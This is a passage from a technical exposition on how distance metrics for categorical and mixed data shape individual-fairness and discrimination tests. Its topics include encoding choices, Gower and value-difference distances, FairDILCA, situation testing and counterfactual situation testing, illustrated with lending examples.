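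Narrower bands reduce the problem but still separate people on either side of a boundary. For example, Wilson and Martinez, in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, divide the length of one part of an iris flower into five equal bands, with a boundary at 5.02. A flower measuring 5.1 then shares a band with one measuring 5.7 but not with one measuring 5.0. On datasets without unordered categories, a distance that used such bands was about 4 per cent less accurate on average than the alternatives.

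### One-hot encoding

Many programs accept only numbers, so researchers often turn each category into a column of its own. With one column for private employment and one for local government, A's job type becomes (0, 1) and B's becomes (1, 0). The squared Euclidean distance between them is

(0 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² = 2

With one-hot encoding, every mismatch adds 2 to the distance, whichever categories are involved. *Learning Unified Distance Metric for Heterogeneous Attribute Data Clustering* (2026) also criticises one-hot encoding because it cannot represent different degrees of dissimilarity and so may lose information. If all the attributes are categorical, one-hot encoding doubles the overlap distance, so everyone keeps the same neighbours and the same ties, but the Lipschitz condition becomes half as strict.

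When the data also include numbers, a difference in category can count for more than a difference in number. If a program scales age from 0 for the youngest applicant to 1 for the oldest, age adds at most 1 to the squared distance, while a mismatch in one-hot encoded job type adds 2. Two applicants of the same age with different job types are then farther apart than the youngest and oldest applicants with the same job type. Multiplying the one-hot columns by about 0.71 (one divided by the square root of 2) reduces the amount each mismatch adds to 1.

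Leaving out a column also changes the distances. Analysts often drop one column per attribute because the others determine its value. Suppose the job types are private, local government and self-employed, and the analyst drops the column for private employment. A private employee is then (0, 0), a local government employee (1, 0) and a self-employed person (0, 1). The private employee is at squared distance 1 from each of the other two, who are at squared distance 2 from each other. Dropping a column is harmless in many prediction models, but here it makes private employment the category closest to each of the others.

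In tools like AIF360, the distance depends on the columns supplied, so whoever prepares them helps decide who counts as similar, perhaps without realising it.

### Why standardising makes rare categories distant

Another common step is to standardise every column by dividing it by its standard deviation. This puts numbers in different units on a similar scale, but it has a strange effect on one-hot columns. If a share p of people belong to a category, its column has variance p × (1 − p), which is small for rare categories. After standardising, a mismatch between categories a and b adds

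1 / (p_a × (1 − p_a)) + 1 / (p_b × (1 − p_b))

to the squared distance. Waller and colleagues give the number of people of each race in the cleaned *Adult* data but do not calculate these distances. The formula gives:

| Race | People | Share | 1 / (p × (1 − p)) | Squared distance from White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38,903 | 86.0% | 8.3 | 0 |
| Black | 4,228 | 9.3% | 11.8 | 20.1 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,303 | 2.9% | 35.7 | 44.1 |
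| American Indian or Eskimo | 435 | 1.0% | 105.0 | 113.3 |
| Other | 353 | 0.8% | 129.1 | 137.4 |

For White and Black, for example, the sum is 8.3 + 11.8 = 20.1. A mismatch between "White" and "Other" adds almost seven times as much to the squared distance, only because fewer people are in the "Other" category. The same formula gives 9.1 for a mismatch between men and women. Two people would have to differ by nearly 12 standard deviations on a numerical attribute to add as much as a mismatch between "White" and "Other".

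With distances this large, the five nearest neighbours of someone in the "Other" category will almost always be in that category too. If a lender refuses all 353 people in the category, each refusal looks consistent. The underlying problem, which Wilson and Martinez noticed, is that dividing by the standard deviation gives a large weight to attributes that almost always have the same value.

Dividing an attribute into more categories can also increase its influence on the distance. van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, note that the squared difference between two people on a standardised column averages 2, whatever the column's distribution. An attribute with five columns, such as race, therefore adds 10 on average, while sex, with two columns, adds 4 and a numerical attribute such as age adds 2.

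### Gower distance

Gower distance, which the statistician John Gower proposed in 1971, handles numbers and categories separately. It uses a match or mismatch for each category and a scaled difference for each number, then averages over the m attributes:

d(x, y) = (1/m) × the sum over all attributes i of d_i

- for a category, d_i is 0 if the values match and 1 if they do not
- for a number, d_i is |x_i − y_i| divided by the range of attribute i in the data

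Suppose the lender also knows the applicants' ages, which run from 20 to 70. A and B are both 30 and D is 55. If we leave out race, the distance from A to B is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33, because only job type differs. The distance from A to D is (0 + 0 + 25/50)/3 = 0.17. The 25-year age gap counts half as much as a difference in job type, and only a 50-year gap would count equally.

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) use Gower distance to look for discrimination. They find people similar to someone who complains of unfair treatment, leaving out protected attributes, then compare how often the decision-maker refused those in the protected group and those outside it. Consistency scores can also use distances for mixed data. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) applies the score to fraud detection, using two such distances and five neighbours.

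Although each attribute can add at most 1 before averaging, categories tend to dominate. Two people with different categories always add the full 1, while most pairs of people are fairly close on any number. Van de Velden and colleagues calculated or simulated how much different kinds of attribute add on average:

| Attribute | Average contribution before dividing by m |
|---|---|
| Number, evenly spread | 0.33 |
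| Number, bell-shaped (500 people) | 0.19 |
| Number, strongly skewed (500 people) | 0.09 |
| Category with two equally common values | 0.50 |
| Category with five equally common values | 0.80 |

A category with five values can therefore count almost nine times as much as a skewed numeric attribute. Incomes and savings are often skewed, so Gower distance may give little weight to information that matters a great deal in a loan decision. A single extreme value makes this worse by stretching the range. If almost everyone has a value between 0 and 10 but one person has 50, nearly all differences on that attribute shrink to less than 0.2.

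Van de Velden and colleagues propose dividing each attribute's distances by their average, so that every attribute contributes equally overall. They tried this on 408 footballers from the Dutch league, described by seven categorical and seven numerical attributes. The categorical attributes contributed more than the numerical ones under Gower distance, and the new scaling removed the imbalance.

Equal average contributions are not necessarily fair, though. In *Adult*, two people picked at random differ in race about 25 per cent of the time, so under this scaling a mismatch in race would add 4 to the distance, while a mismatch on an attribute with five equally common values would add only 1.25. Van de Velden and colleagues do not claim that their distance is the best one, and say that users who know some attributes are more important should take this into account. A lender nearly always knows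 that some attributes matter more, so equal contributions are at most a starting point.

### Trees and tables of distances

Gower distance still treats every mismatch within an attribute alike. If the categories belong to a classification scheme, the distance can depend on how far apart they are in it. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026), a paper on data privacy, suggests arranging such categories in a tree and counting the branches between them:

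d(u, v) = depth(u) + depth(v) − 2 × depth(the lowest point in the tree that contains both)

Suppose a tree of job types first divides into government and private sector. Government then divides into local, state and federal, and the private sector into employees and the self-employed. Local and state government are each two levels down and meet one level down, so their distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. Local government and private employees meet only at the top, so their distance is 4. Dividing by 4 turns these distances into 0.5 and 1.

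The distances depend on who draws the tree. If it first separates all employees from the self-employed, local government is as close to private employment as to state government. For a loan decision, where a steady wage may matter more than who pays it, this tree may be better. The method also doesn't help with a yes-or-no attribute, since two values can have only one distance between them.

Another option is to set the distance between every pair of categories by hand. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) does this for *Adult* to find realistic changes to a person's record that would alter a decision. Moving from farming or fishing to a professional occupation has a distance of 4, while moving from widowed to never married has an infinite distance because it is impossible. When the search minimised the number of mismatches, it changed an average of 2.55 attributes,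 and the total hand-set distance was 191. When it minimised the hand-set distance instead, it still changed an average of 2.55 attributes, but the total distance was only 5.7. Changes with the same number of mismatches can therefore differ greatly in how realistic they are.

These distances measure how hard it is for one person to change, not how alike two people are. A widow cannot become a woman who never married, but the two may be equally good candidates for a loan.

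### Categories with similar outcomes

Value-difference measures avoid hand-written tables by using past outcomes. Two categories are close if people in them had similar results:

d(u, v) = the sum over all outcomes c of |P(c | u) − P(c | v)|

P(c | u) is the share of people in category u who had outcome c. Some versions square the differences between two categories' shares. The computer scientists Craig Stanfill and David Waltz introduced the idea in 1986. It is appealing because the distance fits the task. In Wilson and Martinez's example, red is closer to green than to blue for a program that has to recognise apples.

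A value-difference measure can be useful for numbers too. If an aircraft suits pilots of medium height, very short and very tall candidates are both unsuitable, so it places them close together even though their heights are far apart.

In *Adult*, 26.2 per cent of white people, 12.6 per cent of Black people and 28.3 per cent of Asian or Pacific Islander people earn more than $50,000. The distance between "White" and "Black" is therefore |0.262 − 0.126| + |0.738 − 0.874| = 0.27. The distance between "White" and "Asian or Pacific Islander" is 0.04.

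The same calculation is dangerous when applied to the lender's own decisions. In the six-person example, the lender accepted every white applicant and refused the only Black one, so the distance between the two races is |1 − 0| + |0 − 1| = 2, the largest possible. The more a lender has discriminated in the past, the greater this distance, and a Lipschitz condition based on it would allow the lender to keep discriminating.

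Leaving out race, which is a separate decision, does not fully solve the problem. The lender accepted two of the three applicants with a bachelor's degree and everyone with a high-school diploma or a master's. A's refusal is the only reason for this difference, but it puts a bachelor's degree at distance 0.67 from both of the other qualifications, which are at distance 0 from each other. The lender also accepted three of the four local government employees and both private ones, so these job types are at distance 0.5. Adding up the distances for job type and education gives:

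| Distance from A, without race | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| One-hot, squared Euclidean | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Education ordered as 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Value difference | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.67 |

D is always the nearest. The next nearest is B under the value-difference measure, but C and F under ordered education. With only six people, the value differences are mostly due to chance. They would be more stable in a large dataset, but a neighbourhood where a lender had refused most applicants because of their race would still be far from other neighbourhoods.

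Using actual repayments instead of past decisions would remove the lender's prejudice from the calculation, although repayments can still reflect unequal wages or worse loan terms. Rare categories are another difficulty because a few outcomes can determine their position. A category that never appeared in the past data has no position, and Wilson and Martinez set its probabilities to 0.

### Predicting labels with different distances

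In 1997, Wilson and Martinez compared six distances on 48 datasets from the UCI repository. For each distance, a program predicted a record's label by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. The table gives the average accuracy for four of the distances.

| Distance | All 48 datasets | Datasets with no continuous attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, with categories as numbers | 80.8% | 76.6% |
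| Overlap for categories, scaled differences for numbers | 81.3% | 78.8% |
| Value difference for categories, scaled differences for numbers | 83.8% | 86.6% |
| Value difference for both, with smoothing between bands | 85.6% | 86.6% |

Value differences are more accurate than overlap on average, but much of the advantage comes from a few datasets. On Monks-2, accuracy rose from 54.7 per cent with overlap to 97.5 per cent with value differences. Among the 35 datasets with some categories, the simpler value-difference method was significantly better than overlap on six and significantly worse on four. On Credit Screening, the closest of these to a lender's problem, overlap was slightly more accurate (81.0 per cent) than the method with the best overall average (80.1 per cent).

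The experiment is also old and did not test fairness. A distance that uses past labels should be good at predicting more labels of the same kind. If those labels are biased decisions, higher accuracy means the program reproduces the bias more closely.

### One-hot against target encoding

Target encoding applies a similar idea to a prediction program's input data, replacing each category with the average outcome of the people in it. In *Adult*, "White" becomes 0.262 and "Black" becomes 0.126. With two outcomes, the difference between two encoded categories is half their value-difference distance, so target encoding can bring in past discrimination in the same way.

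Mougan and colleagues compared target encoding with one-hot encoding on COMPAS data, predicting whether the software had rated a defendant medium or high risk rather than low. They measured fairness between groups, mainly by the gap in true positive rates, the share of people rated medium or high risk whom their model correctly identified. They also tested two ways of making target encoding less precise. One adds random noise to the encoded values during training. The other, smoothing, moves each category's value towards the overall average, with the largest shifts for small categories.

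The results for logistic regression were:

| Encoding | Largest gap, ethnicity or marital status alone | Largest gap, both combined |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 14 and 18 points | 26 points |
| Target, unmodified | 12 and 17 points | 26 points |
| Target, with noise | 1 and 2 points | 16 points |
| Target, with smoothing | 1 point each | 16 points |

Mougan and colleagues conclude that one-hot encoding consistently leads to more discrimination than target encoding. But the two differ by at most 2 points without noise or smoothing. The large improvement comes from adding these, which makes the encoded values less precise.

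Smoothing pulls the values of small categories towards the overall average. Mougan and colleagues give a category's own average a weight of n/(n + m), where n is the number of people in it and m sets the strength of the smoothing, and give the overall average the remaining weight. With the *Adult* figures and m = 1,000, the value for "Other", which has 353 people, rises from 0.127 to 0.216, close to the overall average of 0.248, while the value for "White" barely changes. The gap between the two falls from 0.135 to 0.046. Standardised one-hot columns instead push rare categories further away.

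Very strong smoothing gives every category nearly the same value, which amounts to removing the attribute. Mougan and colleagues found that the most heavily modified target encoding often matched the accuracy and fairness of a program without the protected attribute. Moderate noise reduced the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy, but more noise made predictions drastically worse for Asian and Native American defendants, who each made up less than 1 per cent of the data. Smoothing had almost no effect on a program built from decision trees. These are all group measures, so they do not show whether similar individuals got similar predictions.

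### A learned distance for categorical data

Famiani, Peiretti and Pensa (2024), in *Interpretable Fair Distance Learning for Categorical Data*, proposed FairDILCA, which learns distances between categories without using past decisions. It extends an earlier method, DILCA, which compares two categories by looking at how often each occurs alongside the values of other attributes. These other attributes form the context. The basic formula is

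d(u, v) = √(the sum over all context values x of (P(u | x) − P(v | x))² / the number of context values)

P(u | x) is the share of people with context value x who belong to category u. Famiani and colleagues illustrate the method with 16 invented applicants for technology jobs. Suppose the context for job title is experience, which can be high, medium or low. Cybersecurity analysts make up 1/6 of the applicants with high experience, 2/7 of those with medium and 0 of those with low. The shares for data scientists are 1/6, 1/7 and 0, so the distance between the two jobs is √((0² + (1/7)² + 0²)/3) = 0.08. The shares for software engineers are 1/2, 1/7 and 0, so their distance from cybersecurity analysts is 0.21.

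DILCA can bring in discrimination through the context. In the invented data, applications for part-time work are related to gender, and DILCA uses them to compare job titles. FairDILCA chooses the context with a score that also penalises attributes related to the protected one:

score = (1 − α) × (how closely the attribute is related to the category being compared) + α × (1 − how closely it is related to the protected attribute)

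Both relations range from 0 to 1, and the user sets α. The score doesn't depend on the protected attribute at α = 0 and depends only on it at α = 1. Attributes with a high enough score enter the context, and those less related to the protected attribute count more in the distance. With α = 0.99 in the invented data, only experience remains in the context for job title.

This changes who counts as similar to applicant 14, a man with medium experience who applied for a full-time job as a cybersecurity analyst. DILCA puts him closer to applicant 3, a male data scientist, than to applicant 13, a woman whose record is otherwise identical to his. FairDILCA puts him closer to applicant 13. The firm hired both men and rejected the woman, so comparing him with his nearest applicant reveals the unequal treatment only under FairDILCA. But counting mismatched attributes while ignoring gender would also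 reveal it, because applicants 13 and 14 would be at distance 0.

The formula gives two rare categories a small distance however different the people in them are. If each category makes up less than 1 per cent of the people at every context value, the distance is below 0.01. If the context is unrelated to the attribute, the distance depends only on how common the two categories are. *Learning Unified Distance Metric for Heterogeneous Attribute Data Clustering* likewise warns that methods relying on relationships between attributes may fail when the attributes are independent.

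Famiani and colleagues tested FairDILCA on Adult, Bank Marketing and an obesity dataset of 2,111 people, predicting each person's outcome from the 23 nearest neighbours. FairDILCA generally gave fairer predictions than DILCA. As α increased, its accuracy was more stable than that of CorrelationRemover, which works on one-hot columns. On Adult and Bank Marketing, CorrelationRemover's predictions became less fair as it was set to enforce more fairness.

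The improvement left large gaps between groups. On *Adult*, Famiani and colleagues divided the lowest group's rate of favourable predictions by the highest, so 1 means equal rates. In their charts, this ratio stays below 0.26 for sex and below 0.01 for race at every setting of α. They did not measure consistency or check the Lipschitz condition. FairDILCA also handles only one protected attribute at a time and sorts every numeric attribute into five bands, a step they acknowledge may introduce bias.

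## Which attributes count, and whether protected ones do

Once a program can measure distance on each attribute, someone still has to decide how much each attribute counts. The general formula is

d(x, y) = the sum over all attributes i of w_i × d_i(x, y)

where d_i is the distance between two people on attribute i and w_i is the attribute's weight. A weight of 0 leaves the attribute out. The overlap distance gives every attribute a weight of 1, which may look like a way to avoid the decision.

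With equal weights, the result depends on which columns are in the data. *Adult* records education twice, as a category and as a number that stands for the same category. Waller and colleagues removed the number, which would have made a difference in education count twice as much as a difference in job type. They also removed a column that shows how many people each record represents, since this is not a fact about the person. Even with the right columns, using equal weights means treating a different job type as exactly as important as a different degree, and few lenders would agree with that.

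In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024) give the example of job screening, where the distance could come from weights on candidates' skills and several parties would have to agree on those weights. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that Lenders and Calders developed an algorithm that instead learns the weights from data, to compare similar people and check for discrimination.

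In the six-person example, no choice of weights can put anyone closer to A than D, because D differs from A only in race and everyone else differs in race and something more. But suppose the lender also refused a seventh applicant, G, who is Black, works in the private sector and has only a high-school diploma. If job type and education each have a weight of 1, G is at distance 2 from A, and D's distance equals the weight on race. If that weight is below 2, A's nearest neighbour is D, who got a loan. If it is above 2, the nearest neighbour is G, and A's refusal looks consistent.

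### Leaving race out

A and D are identical only if race has a weight of 0. Any other weight allows them to be treated somewhat differently because of race alone, which discrimination law exists to prevent. *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines distance using every attribute except the decision and membership of the protected group.

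Removing race from the distance is different from removing it from the classifier's inputs. Dwork and colleagues reject the second approach, which they call "fairness through blindness", because other data can reveal the removed attribute. They cite a study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men. A distance that ignores both race and address would expose a lender that uses addresses as a proxy for race, as in redlining.

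Removing race from the distance may achieve little if addresses remain. Where Black and white applicants live in separate neighbourhoods, each applicant's nearest neighbours in the data may live nearby and be of the same race. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) warns that the consistency score can then stay high even if the lender refuses every Black applicant. Whoever builds the distance has to decide whether each attribute related to race matters for the loan.

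### When the distance includes the cause of the refusals

An experiment by Waller and colleagues shows how much difference a single attribute can make. They added a random attribute and used a rule that refused everyone with a 0 on it. Their distance counted mismatches on all attributes, including the new one.

If the distance had ignored the new attribute, each neighbour would have had a 50 per cent chance of being refused, so the chance that all k were refused would have been 0.5 to the power k. The rule would refuse about 4,500 of the 9,045 people in the test data.

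| Neighbours | Refused people whose neighbours were all refused | Expected if the distance ignored the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.6% (about 1,960 people) | 3% (about 140 people) |
| 10 | 23.2% (about 1,040 people) | 0.1% (about 4 people) |
| 15 | 14.7% (about 660 people) | 0.003% (probably nobody) |

The new attribute was only one of 13, but it could determine who counted as nearest, because many people in *Adult* have identical or nearly identical records once numbers are grouped into bands. Suppose that twenty people match a refused person on the other twelve attributes, and that ten have a 0 for the new attribute and were refused, while ten have a 1 and were not. If the distance ignores the new attribute, all twenty tie for nearest, and there is only a 1.6 per cent chance that five chosen at random were all refused. If the distance includes it, the ten with a 0 are at distance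 0 and the ten with a 1 are at distance 1, so all five nearest neighbours were refused.

A weight of 0.001 would have the same effect in this example, because it still breaks the tie. For nearest neighbours, a tiny weight on race can therefore be much worse than none. Under the Lipschitz condition, a weight of 0.001 is almost the same as none, since it allows a difference of only a tenth of a percentage point.

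The missed cases result from the choice of distance. With a weight of 0 on the random attribute, refusing one person and accepting another with an otherwise identical record would violate the Lipschitz condition. Waller and colleagues instead present the missed cases as a limitation of individual fairness, and observe that using more neighbours brings the test closer to group fairness. When at least one neighbour had been accepted, their method always listed the random attribute among the most likely reasons for the refusal.

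The same problem may affect their results for an ordinary classifier trained on *Adult*. The classifier refused 7,252 people in the test data, and 70 per cent of them had five neighbours who were all refused. For the rest, the method listed being female among the most likely reasons in 595 cases, being male in 130, being Black in 245 and being white in 86. The distance included sex and race, so some of the refusals that looked consistent may also have been due to sex or race. Removing these two attributes from the distance would not reduce the 70 per cent as sharply as in the experiment, because sex and race are related to other attributes and the random attribute was not.

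### Using group membership to interpret other attributes

In an example from Dwork and colleagues, talented students choose engineering in the minority culture and finance in the majority culture. This difference is a reason to consider group membership. A metric could set the distance between two students to 0 if they are equally likely to be talented and to 1 otherwise.

| Pair of students | Distance by subject alone | Distance by subject and group |
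|---|---|---|
| Minority engineering, majority finance | 1 | 0 |
| Minority finance, majority finance | 0 | 1 |
| Minority engineering, minority finance | 1 | 1 |

Knowing the students' groups reduces the distance between the first pair and increases the distance between the second, whereas a weight on race would add the same amount to both.

Zemel and colleagues gave LFR separate attribute weights for the protected group and for everyone else. They illustrate why with a university where good grades in economics predict success for students from one community and excellence in sports predicts it for students from another. LFR can give economics more weight in the first community and sports more weight in the second.

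On *Adult*, Zemel and colleagues ranked the attributes by how much their weights differed between women and men. "Never married" differed most, with more weight for women. Whether someone had ever married therefore affected which prototypes they resembled more for women than for men. Zemel and colleagues take this as evidence that their method can adapt the distance when group membership is relevant.

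It is weak evidence that the adapted distance is fairer. Training fits the weights partly to past incomes, so the difference may just reflect how marriage and pay were related for women in 1994. Separate weights can also give a man and a woman different chances when their records differ only in sex, as A's and D's differ only in race. In the earlier example of loans and schooling, if the model used the smaller weight for men and the larger one for women, a man with 13 years of schooling would have a 33 per cent chance of a loan and a woman with the same schooling 20 per cent. At 15 years, he would have a 57 per cent chance and she would have 70.

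Separate weights also do not fully solve the problem of the two cultures. With one attribute and two prototypes, as in the schooling example, a positive weight can change how much the attribute counts in each group, but it cannot make finance a sign of talent in one group and a lack of it in the other. Both groups share the same prototypes, so moving towards the better one helps members of either group.

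### Adjusting the metric for disadvantage

A metric can also use group membership to compensate for unequal opportunities. Dwork and colleagues mention that some college admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups. Suppose three disadvantaged applicants score 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200, and three others score 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300. Let the distance between two applicants be the difference in their scores divided by 1,000. Pairing each disadvantaged applicant with someone who scored 100 points more gives the smallest possible average distance, so the Earthmover distance between the groups is 0.1. The Lipschitz condition then allows their admission rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points.

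Adding 100 points to each disadvantaged applicant's score reduces the Earthmover distance to 0, so the condition guarantees equal rates. Distances within each group stay the same. But the distance between the two applicants who both scored 1,200 rises from 0 to 0.1, so the college may give the disadvantaged one a chance of admission up to 10 percentage points higher.

The reasoning behind this kind of affirmative action, as Dwork and colleagues describe it, is that the original metric may not reflect potential that people could not develop because they lacked resources. It may then be more appropriate to compare one of the strongest members of the disadvantaged group with one of the strongest members of the other group than with somebody who has the same score. They suggest seeking a new metric that is as close as possible to the original but makes the Earthmover distance between the groups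 small.

A regulator can use this to calculate the adjustment, but must first decide that the gap in scores reflects unequal opportunities and should not affect admissions. If the gap reflects a real difference in how well students will cope with the course, the adjusted metric treats unlike applicants as alike. The law may also forbid the adjustment. In 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-based affirmative action in college admissions.

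### Situation testing

Situation testing uses group membership to choose whom to compare but leaves it out of the distance measure. It began as a way to gather evidence for discrimination cases. As Qureshi and colleagues describe it, investigators match pairs of testers on everything that might affect the outcome except, for example, race, then send both to rent the same flat or apply for the same job and record what happens. This is expensive, and investigators cannot control everything, such as who else applies.

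Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, replaced the testers with records of past decisions. For a woman who complains about a bank, their method finds the k women most similar to her and, separately, the k men most similar to her. It then calculates

difference = share of the women refused − share of the men refused

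If the difference is large enough, the method labels her as a victim of discrimination. An investigator can train a second program on these labels to describe which kinds of people the bank discriminates against. The 2011 method also changes the bank's decisions about the labelled people before training a new classifier, to keep it from learning the same pattern.

A version of the test by Alvarez and Ruggieri also checks whether the difference could be due to chance. It subtracts a margin of error from the difference, and counts the result as statistically significant if the remainder is above 0. At the usual 5 per cent level, the margin is

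1.645 × √((p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / k)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of women and men refused. Suppose k is 15 and the bank refused 12 of the women and 6 of the men. The difference is 0.4 and the margin is 0.27, so the result is significant. If the bank had refused 8 of the women, the difference would be 0.13 and the margin 0.30, so it would not be.

Separate searches would have solved the problem in the experiment with the random attribute. If an investigator treated that attribute as the protected one, all the neighbours with a 0 would be refused and all those with a 1 accepted. The difference would be 1 for every refused person, whether k was 5, 10 or 15. However, the investigator has to know which attribute to suspect, which Waller and colleagues' method does not require.

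The separate searches can create a different problem, because the k nearest men may be less like the woman than the k nearest women are. Setting a maximum distance is one remedy, but it may leave too few people to compare. Qureshi and colleagues add a second remedy for attributes related to both group and outcome. Their example is working hours, since women often work fewer hours than men and people who work fewer hours tend to earn less.

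They estimate each man's propensity score e, the probability that someone with his attributes belongs to the protected group, and give him a weight of e / (1 − e). Suppose a bank refused three of the four women most similar to a complainant. Of the six men most similar to her, it refused both of those who work 30 hours a week and one of the four who work 40. The unweighted refusal rates are 75 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men. If the propensity score is 0.75 at 30 hours and 0.4 at 40 hours, the men's weights are 3 and 0.67. Their weighted refusal rate is 77 per cent, so the apparent discrimination disappears.

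### Comparing a woman with the man she might have been

Alvarez and Ruggieri would question whether it should disappear. If women work fewer hours because they do most of the childcare, the shorter hours are an effect of gender. In *Mutatis Mutandis* they imagine a researcher, Clara, whose university denies her tenure because she has published only 12 papers. A male colleague with 12 papers was also denied tenure, so the usual comparison gives no evidence of discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and motherhood tends to reduce the time women have for research. Perhaps she should be compared with a man who published 18 papers and got tenure.

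Alvarez and Ruggieri draw on the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who objects to the idea of two people who are identical except for their race. Race has affected people's schooling, work and income, so changing it while holding everything else fixed ignores much of its effect. Alvarez and Ruggieri think the usual comparison can still be useful for finding direct discrimination. For indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts a group at a disadvantage, they propose adjusting the other attributes too.

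Their 2025 method, counterfactual situation testing, does this with a causal model, a set of equations that describe how the protected attribute affects the others. They demonstrate it on 5,000 invented loan applicants. In this model, being a woman reduces salary by an average of $15,000. It also reduces the account balance by an average of $1,200, plus 30 cents for every dollar of lost salary. The bank doesn't consider gender. It approves a loan if the salary plus five times the balance is more than $225,000.

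For a woman who earns $35,000, the method works out how much of her salary and balance the model does not attribute to gender, changes her gender to male, and recalculates both figures. Her male counterpart earns $50,796 and has a balance of $13,852. The method still compares her with the women closest to her, but it looks for the men closest to this counterpart, whereas ordinary situation testing would look for men who earn about $35,000.

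The example shows how the comparison changes, but it does not show discrimination. The paper gives the woman's balance as both $7,048 and $7,948, and with either figure her total is below $75,000. Her counterpart's total is about $120,000, so the bank would refuse him as well. The adjustment can change the decision for women nearer the cutoff. A woman with a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $26,000 has a total of $220,000, just too low for a loan. Her counterpart, found by removing the average effects of gender, has a salary of $105,000 and a balance of $31,700. His total is $263,500, which is enough for a loan.

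### What the adjustment changes

Alvarez and Ruggieri counted everyone for whom the refusal rate was higher in the protected group of neighbours than in the other group. With k = 15, the two versions of the test found the following numbers of possible cases:

| Data and protected attribute | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|
| Invented loans, gender (1,712 women) | 55 | 288 |
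| Law school, race (about 3,500 non-white applicants) | 33 | 256 |
| Law school, gender (about 9,500 women) | 77 | 78 |

The 288 loan cases include all 55 that the ordinary test found. In the other 233, the bank had refused, on average, 92 per cent of the similar women and 99 per cent of the men closest to the complainant, so the ordinary comparison showed no discrimination. But the bank had refused only 5 per cent of the men closest to her counterpart.

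This does not show that the counterfactual version is more accurate. Alvarez and Ruggieri built a disadvantage for women into the loan data and gave the method the equations that produced it. The law-school data describe 21,790 real applicants, but the researchers generated the admission decisions with a rule based on the typical grades and test scores of students at a top law school.

The law-school results also show how strongly the findings depend on the causal model. According to its estimates, being non-white lowers an applicant's test score by 4.64 points and their grade average by 0.22, while being female lowers the test score by 0.61 but raises the grade average by 0.13. The admissions rule has a cutoff of 20.8, and on that scale the adjustment is about 2 points for race and less than 0.2 for gender. The two versions give similar results for gender because the adjustment is so small.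 At k = 25, the counterfactual version found 106 cases and the ordinary one found 117.

The results also depend on whether the test considers protected attributes one at a time. Alvarez and Ruggieri tested separately for discrimination against non-white people and against women, and with k = 15 found eight non-white women who appeared to face both. When they treated being a non-white woman as a single protected attribute, they found 130. For most of these women, the test for gender alone showed almost no difference, so requiring both tests to show discrimination excluded them. EU law recognises only claims that treat each attribute separately.

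### Whether to trust the causal model

The adjusted comparison is only as accurate as the model behind it. If the true effects of gender in the invented loan data were a tenth as large, the woman with a total of $220,000 would have a counterpart with $224,350, and the bank would refuse them both. Her apparent case therefore depends on an estimate that both she and the bank would have reason to dispute.

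Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that there is no true model to check the equations against. Different models can fit the same data, and a model can leave out something that affects several attributes at once. They want the people involved to agree on a model, and argue that agreement matters more than whether the model is exactly true. Agreement seems unlikely in a lawsuit, where one side benefits from a large estimated effect and the other from a small one. Alvarez and Ruggieri expect the ordinary comparison to remain preferred, since it is easier to justify.

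Kohler-Hausmann goes further. She largely opposes using causal models to test for discrimination, and is suspicious of any attempt to measure an effect of race. Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that she offers no alternative, and that a model which allows other attributes to change with race avoids the mistake she identified. This answers her complaint about comparing people who are identical except for race, but not her doubt that a model can isolate the effect of race, because adjusting the other attributes requires isolating that effect.

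Even a correct model would not determine what the bank should do. The woman who earns $35,000 might have earned $50,796 as a man, but she has to repay the loan from her actual salary. Alvarez and Ruggieri treat their results as initial evidence, which a bank could answer by showing that it needs to consider income and savings. They accept that society may not want fairer lending if it makes banks insolvent or applicants bankrupt.

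## Where a task-specific metric can come from

Dwork and colleagues did not supply a metric, but they suggested several ways to get one. The easiest is to adopt a measure that lenders or colleges already use, such as a credit score. They caution in a footnote that because a credit score is a single number, people naturally read it as a measure of quality, whereas the metric is supposed to measure similarity. In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), Kim, Reingold and Rothblum raise the more serious problem that the scores may themselves encode past discrimination, in which case a better metric may need human judgement.

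Where no suitable measure exists, Dwork and colleagues think that machine learning can find distances between people in the same group, but that comparing people from different groups may need human insight. Metric labelling is one way to combine the two. A program first learns the distances within the majority, and an expert then matches each minority member to a majority member. In the example of the two cultures, the expert would match a minority engineering student with a majority finance student. The minority student would then be assigned the finance student's distances to everyone else. With 900 people in the majority and 100 in the minority, the expert makes 100 matches instead of 90,000 comparisons between the groups.

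A panel of experts could also state distances directly, but 1,000 applicants make 499,500 pairs. Dwork and colleagues therefore ask how few pairs the panel has to judge. If d* is the correct metric and d is the estimate, they want the distortion to be at most a chosen factor C:

d*(x, y) / C ≤ d(x, y) ≤ C × d*(x, y) for every x and y

With C = 2, a true distance of 0.2 may be estimated at anything from 0.1 to 0.4. If the estimate is 0.4, the lender could treat the two applicants twice as differently as it should. Dividing every estimate by C prevents this, but can make the Lipschitz condition up to C² times as strict as necessary, which is four times here. Dwork and colleagues leave open how many questions are needed. They point to known ways of summarising a metric compactly, which may work if the distances between some pairs can be distorted by any amount. People in those pairs might then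 have no protection.

### Asking one fair-minded judge

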